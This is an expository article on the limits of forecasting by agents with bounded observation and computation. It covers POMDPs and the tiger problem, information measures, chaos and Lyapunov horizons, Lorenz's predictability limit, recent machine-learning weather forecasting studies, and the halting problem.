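# Prediction and control by agents with limited observation and computation

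## Agents that see part of the world and compute for a limited time

A bounded agent is anything that forecasts, decides and acts with limited observations, memory, computing time and means of action. People, companies, chess programs and robots are all bounded agents. The theory of such agents comes from probability, control engineering, computer science and the physics of chaotic systems. Most of it compares what an ideal reasoner could do with what an agent can do within these limits.

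The standard picture of an ideal reasoner is the intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in *Essay on probabilities* in 1814. It knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and it is vast enough to analyse these data. For it, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this being. His example of what people can do is predicting a comet's return. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and Alexis Clairaut, after immense calculations of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, predicted when it would next pass the sun. The rest of the essay is about probability, which Laplace took to depend partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

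Unlike any real agent, it knows the state exactly, has unlimited computation, and does not need to act from inside the world.

The state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next. Real agents measure only a little of it, with finite precision, and more intelligence does not remove these limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a machine that has any amount of computing power but still obeys the laws of physics. Even this machine would need perfectly precise measurements to eliminate its uncertainty, and our universe does not seem to allow them.

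Computation takes time and hardware. Clairaut's calculations were long, but the comet moved slowly enough for him to finish before it returned. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, however accurate it is.

Laplace does not mention the advantage of standing outside, but his picture depends on it, because his intelligence only contemplates. An agent inside the world changes what it is trying to forecast whenever it acts. Its own sensors and memory are part of the system, and it usually pays for looking, in money or in time. (Being inside has an upside as well: such an agent can walk over and look, or push the world into a condition that is easier to predict.)

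### Prediction, planning and control

Someone who forecasts whether it will rain this afternoon is predicting something their actions don't affect. Someone who works out which trains to take to reach a distant town by noon is planning. They compare the futures that different courses of action would lead to, and choose among them. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) first fix what the agent will do and predict the resulting states, then ask what the agent should do.

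A person adjusting an unfamiliar shower turns the tap, feels the water, turns the tap back a little, and feels again. This is feedback control, which means acting repeatedly on fresh observations. The person doesn't need to forecast far ahead or know how the boiler works.

A limit on one of these abilities often does not imply a limit on another. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot change them. Almost everybody can keep a shower at a comfortable temperature, although nobody could say what temperature it would reach in five minutes if left alone.

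### Acting on a hidden state

The standard model of acting on a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for researchers in artificial intelligence. Time runs in steps, and the model has these parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the true one at each step;
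- a set of actions open to the agent;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations that the agent may receive;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), the expected immediate gain or loss from action a in state s.

The agent tries to maximize its total reward, often with later rewards discounted. To do this, it needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations and actions.

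The Markov assumption is that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If the last few steps also matter, the modeller can include them in the state, which enlarges the set of states.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives two everyday examples of hidden state. In Battleship, the hidden state is the opponent's layout of ships, and each shot reveals a little of it. A parent deciding whether to feed a baby cannot see hunger and has to guess it from the time since the last feed and the baby's fussing.

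The model is generous to the agent in one respect. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of how its world works, which means that it knows all the probabilities in the list. It keeps Laplace's knowledge of the laws, in a probabilistic version, and loses sight only of the state. An agent that has to learn the laws as well is worse off. (The ideal version of that agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and which no computer can run.)

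Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on a belief: the probability distribution over states, given everything it has observed and done so far. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief assigns to state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) ] ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum in brackets is the probability, under the old belief, that the world is in state s′ after the action, added up over every state it could have come from. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the agent's observation would be in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

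Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal at the third. A robot can observe only whether it is on the goal. It starts on one of the other three squares, each with probability one third, and tries to move east. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if a wall blocks it. If the robot does not see the goal after its first move, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end.

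An agent that computes its belief correctly needs no other memory, because further detail about its past would not improve its estimate of the present state or its expected reward. A single best guess is not enough. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Its best action may be to go and read a sign on the wall, but it would have no reason to do so if it kept only the guess "fourth floor".

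Keeping no memory at all is worse still. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman note that an agent that reacts only to its latest observation can perform arbitrarily badly, because places that look identical may require different actions. They also explain that an agent that rates its prospects by averaging rewards over its belief cannot gain by deluding itself that it is in a good state, because the update rule determines its belief.

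### The tiger problem

The usual worked example is a puzzle from the same researchers. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and doesn't change what is behind the doors. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. After the agent opens either door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

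At the start the belief is 0.5 for each side, and opening a door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average. Listening is far cheaper. Say that the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the reweighing matters:

P(tiger left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

The agent should not open the right-hand door now. It would find the reward 85% of the time, but the expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

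The agent listens again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right, the two growls cancel, the belief returns to 0.5, and the agent has lost 2 in reward by listening twice.

The best action also depends on how many moves are left. On the last move, opening a door is better than listening only when the agent's belief that the tiger is on one particular side exceeds 0.90. With two moves left, opening a door first is never better than listening, because the tiger then moves and the agent can't make good use of the last move.

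Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for a game that goes on indefinitely, with later rewards discounted. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. It can follow this policy with a simple counter, without computing probabilities or applying Bayes' rule while it plays, and still do as well as any agent with equally accurate hearing. In general, finding the best policy takes much more computation than this example suggests, but the resulting policy can still be easy to carry out.

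We can calculate from their numbers that a round under the best policy takes about 2.7 listens and earns about 4 points after the penalty for listening. The agent opens the tiger's door about once in 33 rounds. If it waited until it had heard three more growls from one door than from the other, it would make that mistake only about once in 183 rounds and earn about 5.2 points per round. Waiting would be right if there were only one round, but it is a mistake in the repeated game because the extra listening delays the next prize. An optimal agent therefore sometimes opens the tiger's door, and an observer who sees this happen learns very little about whether the agent reasons well.

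An agent with less reliable observations should gather more of them before acting. In the tiger problem, an agent listens for growls to learn which of two doors hides a tiger. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the probability of hearing a growl from the correct door from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy was to keep listening until the agent had heard five more growls from one door than from the other.

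### Entropy and mutual information

How much does one growl reveal? Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, has a unit for the answer. The entropy of an unknown state S is

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and it measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make 1 bit, four make 2 bits, and certainty is 0 bits.

In *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, Chodrow (2017) interprets the entropy formula through forecasting. A forecaster states probabilities in advance, then receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Entropy is the smallest average penalty that anyone can achieve, and a forecaster achieves it by reporting the true distribution. Up to scale and a constant, the logarithmic penalty is the only one that makes honest reporting the best strategy and depends only on the probability of the event that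 occurred.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

Here H(S | O) is the entropy that remains after the observation, averaged over the possible observations. In the tiger problem the agent begins with 1 bit of uncertainty. After one growl it assigns probability 0.85 to one of the two doors, which leaves 0.61 bits, so the growl carries 0.39 bits. Two growls together carry about 0.60 bits rather than 0.78, because the second partly repeats the first. A growl that is right only 65% of the time carries 0.07 bits, which is why that agent has to listen for so long.

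Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can increase it. An agent that has heard one growl on the left and then hears one on the right goes from 0.61 bits of uncertainty back up to 1. The number of bits an agent gains also doesn't determine how much reward they bring. Early in the game, the 0.39 bits from a single growl are well worth the reward the agent gives up to listen, but on the last move they are useless because the agent should leave both doors shut whichever side the growl came from.

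### Shortage of information and shortage of computation

Suppose that the agent takes its signal O and computes something from it, f(O). The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(S; f(O)) ≤ I(S; O)

No computation on a signal yields more information about the state than the signal carried. The function f can be a simple filter or an enormous neural network, and it can use randomness, as long as it has no other access to the state. Xie summarizes the theorem in lecture slides as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the two sides are equal when f is reversible, which means that processing loses no information. An agent that has heard one growl has 0.39 bits of information about the tiger, however long it computes.

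The theorem is easy to apply too broadly. Its limit depends on everything the agent has received, including background knowledge. If the raw sound contains finer clues than "left" or "right", the limit should be calculated from the raw sound. That limit is higher, and a more capable listener may well get closer to it. The theorem also covers only signals the agent already has. An agent can gain a great deal of information by using computation to decide what to observe next.

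A signal can also contain a lot of information that an agent lacks the computation to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense, because an interceptor with infinite computation could decrypt them, but an interceptor with ordinary computers learns practically nothing from them.

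Suppose instead that a sender has one order to transmit, "attack" or "wait", and tosses a fair coin, swapping the two words on heads. An interceptor who never sees the coin reads "attack" half the time, whichever order was meant. The mutual information between the order and the intercepted word is zero, so no amount of computation can help. This interceptor knows as little about the order as the previous one, but needs to see the coin rather than get a faster computer or a better algorithm.

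Xu and colleagues defined a measure of information that suits the interceptor with ordinary computers. Like mutual information, it is a difference between two entropies, but it counts only the forecasting methods that the agent can run. If the agent can run every method, the measure equals Shannon's mutual information. If the agent can read plain language but cannot break codes, an encrypted message has a value near zero and its decrypted text has a high value. Computation can therefore create information by this measure, which Xu and colleagues say violates the data processing inequality.

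*Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure and denies that it violates Shannon's inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. This seems right about the theorem, which concerns mutual information and remains true. The inequality does fail for the new measure, but that is a different quantity. The confusion is an old one. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) recounts that an eminent physicist once demanded that its author explain how information could increase in computation when Shannon's theory forbids it. The paper's reply is that any increase is relative to an observer or user.

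Pseudorandom generators show how much an observer's computational limits can matter. Such a generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output still has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed until it found one that produces the output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) cannot tell the output of a strong generator from true coin tosses. Strong generators are only conjectured to exist, though cryptography relies heavily on that conjecture.

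An agent may fail to predict something because it lacks computation, information or both. If unlimited computation on the same data would have helped, the agent was short of computation, and better hardware, better algorithms or more time might close some of the gap. Otherwise, it was short of information and needed another observation. Many real failures involve both shortages, and the question is then how much of the error each accounts for.

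A shortage of information also tends to grow the further ahead the agent forecasts. A signal received today is related to next week's state only through today's state, unless the agent acts on the signal. The data processing inequality therefore applies again, and the signal cannot carry more bits about next week's state than about today's. In the tiger problem, two agreeing growls leave only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about where the tiger is, but once a door opens and the tiger moves, they carry no information about its new location. Most systems lose information more gradually.

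## How errors grow in a forecast

A clock that gains one second a day is thirty seconds wrong after a month. If it gains only a tenth of a second a day, it takes ten months to be thirty seconds wrong. These errors grow in proportion to time, so making the clock ten times more accurate keeps it within the same error for ten times as long. In a chaotic system, errors multiply instead of adding up, and the same improvement extends the forecast by much less.

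### The horizon formula

Imagine two copies of a system that start in almost the same state, a distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

for as long as it stays small. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, define it as the average growth rate over a very long run, for an infinitesimally small starting error:

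λ = lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) ln(δ(t) / δ₀)

A system with many variables has many such exponents, because errors in some directions grow while errors in others shrink. Almost any error has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon dominates. "The" Lyapunov exponent therefore means the largest one, and the system is chaotic if that exponent is positive.

Suppose that a forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ. The forecast stays useful until the time T at which δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

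T = (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀)

If Δ is the typical distance between two states picked at random, then T is the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

The starting error appears only inside the logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds the same amount of time to the horizon. If errors double every day, each improvement adds 3.3 days, and adding 33 days would require measurements ten billion times more accurate. Heninger and Johnson guess that something like this explains why weather forecasting skill has improved at a steady pace while the computing power behind it has grown exponentially.

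The formula can also be expressed in bits. Each time the error doubles, the agent loses one bit of information about the state, so it loses λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time. If errors grow in several directions at once, the losses typically add up. Even unlimited computation would not recover the lost bits, because the agent lacks the information needed to compute them.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

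Jeffrey Heninger works through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces between three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. There is no friction or slope, and the ball leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived.

The ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. Now send a second ball along a parallel path, displaced by a tiny distance db. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference is

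dθ = db / (R cos θ) ≥ db / R

A bounce turns a ball through 2θ, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. Both balls then travel at least a distance L to the next disk, so they arrive at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) db. With these dimensions 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, after 12 bounces. It is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball could hit the next disk dead centre or miss it altogether.

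With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, one can predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer and adds fewer than nine. Measuring a thousand times more finely than that, if anyone could, would add about four more.

Heninger sets the limit at the width of an atom partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing a particle's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves its position uncertain by around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, an error that would take about 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disk. A better reason for the atomic limit is that the surfaces of the ball and the disks consist of atoms that jiggle with heat. The choice between the two limits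 hardly matters, though, because making the starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at a particular ramp, which scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. The limit on predicting the ball's path between the disks applies to every player, but good players seldom have to predict it because they keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

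### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for some fluids the forecast horizon has a limit, however precise the measurements are. Under the horizon formula, by contrast, an agent can reach any horizon by adding enough digits to its measurements.

His argument depends on errors of different sizes growing at different rates. The Lyapunov exponent gives the growth rate only of infinitesimal errors. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces it with a finite-size exponent, calculated from the average time an error of a given size takes to grow by a fixed factor. The horizon is the sum of these times from the starting error up to the tolerance. Larger errors usually grow more slowly, so using the growth rate of tiny errors in the simple formula gives a horizon that is too short.

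If smaller errors grow faster, each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

A turbulent fluid contains swirls, or eddies, of many sizes. An error in the small eddies disturbs eddies twice as large, which disturb eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that the last step, to the largest eddies, takes five days. The table compares a fluid in which every step takes equally long with one in which each step takes 0.63 times as long as the next larger one.

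| Size of the eddies that contain the starting error, relative to the largest | Days until the largest eddies are wrong, if all steps take equally long | Days if smaller steps are faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1/32 | 25 | 12.2 |
| 1/1,024 | 50 | 13.4 |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 100 | 13.5 |

The numbers in the last column never exceed 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63), about 13.5 days, however small the starting error. In the middle column, each halving of the starting error adds another five days, without limit.

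*The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) concludes that such fluids, although their equations are deterministic, are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In ordinary chaos, such as the pinball game, a better measurement always improves the forecast a little, but for these fluids there is a time beyond which no measurement improves it.

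In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out motion below some scale, so there are no smaller eddies and the series in the table stops. Forecasts are still limited, because the random thermal motion of molecules disturbs the flow. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) used a simplified numerical model of turbulence and found that the effects of thermal noise alone reach the largest scales within a few turnover times of the large eddies. To forecast further ahead, an agent would have to track the molecules.

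Whether the atmosphere is such a fluid depends on how its energy is spread over the scales, because the sum in the table converges only if the steps get shorter fast enough. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of length) falls off as k^(−p), the turnover time at size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^((3 − p)/2). With p = 5/3, this gives the power of 2/3 used above. With p = 3, the turnover time is the same at every size, as in the middle column, and there is no finite limit to how far ahead the fluid can be predicted.

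Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, report that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used equations for a two-dimensional fluid but emphasized results for the 5/3 spectrum, at the scale of ordinary weather systems. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in a two-dimensional fluid the interaction of many scales can make the large scales more predictable.

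Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest starting errors in the forecasts they examined were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that many forecasts fail because of errors that were large-scale from the beginning, before errors in the smallest eddies could spread to larger scales. Better observation can reduce errors of this kind.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

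According to Lorenz (1975), this theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays but does not determine how fast, so it cannot give a forecast limit in days. He noted that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple numerical models.

The well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts dates back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). They found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. Later simulations didn't change the limit much. One study found that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In others, which compared two nearly identical runs of one detailed model, errors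 levelled off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim challenge all these numbers. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google trained on decades of past weather data to make forecasts. It takes the state of the global atmosphere, computes the state six hours later, then repeats the step from that result. Its starting states usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

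Vonich and Hakim ran the experiment on past weather. They started a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, and computed how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated this many times, fitting two days at first and then longer periods. The resulting changes to the starting state were about as large as the errors such states typically contain.

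They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and fitted 14 days of weather each time. At ten days the mean squared error was 86% lower than in the ordinary forecasts, so the typical error was about 63% smaller. The method improved the forecast every time, by between 77% and 91%.

The longest forecasts come from a smaller sample of 61 starting times, for which Vonich and Hakim used double-precision arithmetic and fitted 32 days. Longer fits need finer adjustments to the starting state, as expected in a chaotic model, and ordinary computer arithmetic does not carry enough digits for them. The resulting forecasts kept a statistically significant correlation with the actual large-scale weather pattern for 33 days. By the usual standard for a useful forecast (a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures from the seasonal average), they lasted 27.5 days.

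If the adjustments only brought the starting states closer to the truth, they should also help a different model. Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network with a different design. Its improvement peaked at day four, when its squared error was 21% lower, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes in only some of the adjusted variables and works on a finer grid. But Vonich and Hakim accept that many of the adjustments were correcting GraphCast's own faults.

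Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting state alone and tuned the model instead, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Even a correction with 1,536 numbers, in a network of about 36 million, reduced it by 71%. When the actual weather is already known, adjusting either the starting state or the model can evidently bring the forecast close to it, so a good fit is weak evidence that the error came from the starting state.

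They then adjusted both at once but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Over ten days, the adjusted starting states on their own reduced GraphCast's error in the large-scale flow by 31%, compared with 79% without this condition. For Pangu-Weather, the reduction rose from 14% to 21%. The accepted changes are more plausible as corrections to the estimated state of the atmosphere, although the two models learned from the same record and may share its mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now write that their results make it less certain that the 30-day fits are evidence of a longer natural limit.

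### Forecasting better by leaving things out

Lorenz's limit comes from tiny errors that grow very fast. Neural networks that forecast the weather lack this fast growth. When two forecasts from a physical model start from minutely different states, the difference between them grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In a typical neural network, the difference grows slowly, at a rate that does not depend on how small it was at the start. The network is still chaotic, but only in the milder way that the pinball is.

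*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer variables or only at larger scales. The networks learn from weather records with grid squares tens of kilometres wide and time steps of several hours. Because these records mostly lack thunderstorms and gusts, the networks never learn how fast errors in those events grow.

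To test the idea, they used a small artificial system, also due to Lorenz, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different versions of the system's history. The networks trained on every variable at the finest time step reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at a time step ten times longer. In the networks trained on this coarser data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

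Leaving out detail improved the forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a coarse network learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones. A model that tracks the small scales individually gets them wrong within hours, and those errors spread to the large scales.

Pangu-Weather allows a test on real weather because it consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network by itself. With the 24-hour step, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour step, tiny errors grew fast, much as in a physical model, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

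Some of the skill lost with 1-hour steps may come only from applying the network 24 times as often as with 24-hour steps, since each application adds a little error. The 1-hour network also produces more small-scale variation than the weather record contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, and they do not claim that the network's error growth is the kind Lorenz described. Their evidence from the artificial system is more convincing because they could add the fast variables there without changing the time step.

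Coarse-graining may also explain why neural networks can forecast the weather from about 40 years of data, which an old argument implied was impossible. One estimate was that a forecaster would need a 10³⁰-year record to find a past day similar enough to today and forecast from what came next. People took this for a limit on all forecasting from data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the estimate assumed a lookup of whole past states, while a neural network learns a smooth rule that also covers states missing from the record.

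Most of these networks produce a single forecast. Newer ones produce a set of forecasts whose spread is meant to reflect the uncertainty, so they might treat small errors more realistically. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these newer networks with the European weather centre's physical model, using 50 forecasts from each over five days.

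In all four models, differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. The spread grew at a realistic rate at scales of 4,000 km and more, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the fast early growth at small scales poorly. That conclusion rests mainly on one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a neural network with physical equations. At a scale of 400 km, its spread started at less than a tenth of the physical model's and remained smaller. The other three started with about the maximum spread possible at that scale, so they could not show fast growth. All the forecasts also began on the same day in June 2021, so the results cover only one weather situation.

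### Is two weeks still the limit?

Nobody has yet forecast the weather a month ahead from what was known at the start. Vonich and Hakim's search added information about the following weeks to their starting states, and they say they have no way of finding such states in real time. When an early version of the work appeared, *30-day forecast?* (Voosen, 2025) also reported that the method works only on past data, and that other experts were cautious about the adjusted starting states.

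They argue that if small disturbances scrambled the large-scale weather within two weeks, there should be no starting state that leads to a correct forecast for day 30, whatever method was used to look for it. The fits are also not trivial, because a 32-day stretch of weather contains about sixty times as many numbers as the starting state they could adjust.

But that starting state still contains 10.8 million numbers, and GraphCast is chaotic, so tiny changes to the state lead to very different weather four weeks later. (Engineers use the same sensitivity to steer chaotic systems with small pushes.) A search that already knows the real weather can therefore find a starting state whose forecast happens to stay close to it. The real atmosphere may have followed its path partly because of small disturbances that GraphCast does not represent, so finding a good forecast this way is weak evidence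 that the atmosphere's own starting state determined the outcome.

The slow growth of errors in neural networks does not show that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. If a model is insensitive to small changes in its starting conditions, two of its forecasts can stay close together while both drift away from the real weather. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may be accurate in this respect, and that small scales affect large ones only weakly. That is possible, but the networks are a poor test of it because they learned from records with most of the small scales removed.

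The best estimate of the limit on forecasting day-to-day weather in the mid-latitudes therefore remains two weeks, or a few days more. This estimate comes mostly from physical simulations that have their own faults, and it could be wrong. A run of forecasts, issued in advance, that still had skill on day 25 would overturn it. The evidence that today's forecasts fall short of the limit, whatever it is, seems much stronger, because Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved when it was given starting states that its designers had no part in choosing.

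### What stays predictable past the horizon

A system can still be predictable in other respects past its horizon. In one example, a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x). Errors double on average at every step, so someone who knows the starting number to 15 decimal places can no longer predict x after about 50 steps. But the long-run distribution is known exactly. For almost every starting number, x is below 0.1 in 20.5% of steps, and that percentage is as good a forecast for the millionth step as for the hundredth.

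Heninger and Johnson write that in relatively simple chaotic systems the statistics of the motion remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A forecaster can also average over details that can no longer be predicted. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which the average of many forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days, longer than a single forecast does.

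Slow, large-scale variables can be predicted further ahead. The temperature of the upper ocean changes over months and affects the odds of wet and dry seasons on nearby continents. Forecasters can use it to predict that a wet winter is more likely than usual, but not what the weather will be on a particular day.

A model that forecasts individual days well can still get these statistics wrong. AI weather models excel at forecasts of up to 15 days, as Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues note in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), but longer runs can go wrong. Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast's weather becomes too variable after 25 to 30 days, and they mention that the model is known to become unstable beyond 45 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry that, in neural networks that simulate climate, coarse-graining may remove something that matters for how the climate responds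 to a change, even though it helps with forecasting next week's large-scale weather.

In some systems, even the statistics can't be predicted. Heninger and Johnson describe non-stationary chaos, in which the averages and typical behaviour change unpredictably over time, so those calculated from a long record may no longer hold. They also describe multistable chaos, in which the same system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. An observer who doesn't know which pattern applies can't even produce a typical example of what comes next. (They add that if single neurons behave in these ways, no simple model of a neuron will be good enough to build a brain from.) Some regularities can persist even in these systems, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies, but they are hard to find.

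Forecasters who learn only from the past have a related problem with extremes. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a study in which neural networks could not forecast events beyond the range of their training data. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the networks learn from similar events in other regions, so a storm without precedent in one city may still be predictable if a similar one has struck another.

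## What finite computation leaves unpredictable

Weather forecasts fail partly because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. But anyone who has a computer program's code and input knows its exact starting state and every rule it follows, so if they still can't predict what it will do, it is because they don't have enough computation.

Many known limits on predicting programs are worst-case results. They prove that no single method succeeds on every case, but they don't establish how often a good method would fail on the cases people care about. Average-case results concern cases drawn at random, so they apply to typical ones.

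### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

Suppose that there were such a program, H. Given any program p and input x, H(p, x) would always finish and would correctly output "halts" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes a program p as its input and works like this:

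- if H(p, p) outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop;
- if H(p, p) outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own code, it loops for ever if H(D, D) outputs "halts" and stops if H(D, D) outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The proof puts no limit on H's time or memory, so a faster computer doesn't help. If a program halts, an observer who runs it will eventually see it halt, but if it is still running after a billion steps, it might halt at the next step or never. Even a program of a few lines can be hard to judge. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false.

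This is a worst-case result and does not show how hard typical programs are to predict. Programmers often prove that particular programs halt. The result also applies only to forecasts with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps, so a forecast with a deadline is always decidable, though it may take a lot of computation.

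In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that the motion of a single particle can be undecidable too. Turing's model of a computer has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Moore stored the tape in the particle's position, with the symbols to the left of the head as the binary digits of one coordinate and those to the right as the digits of another. Moving the head then means roughly doubling one coordinate and halving the other, which is the kind of stretching and folding that happens in chaotic systems. A particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can carry out these steps. Even someone who knows its exact starting position has no general method for deciding whether it will ever reach a given region.

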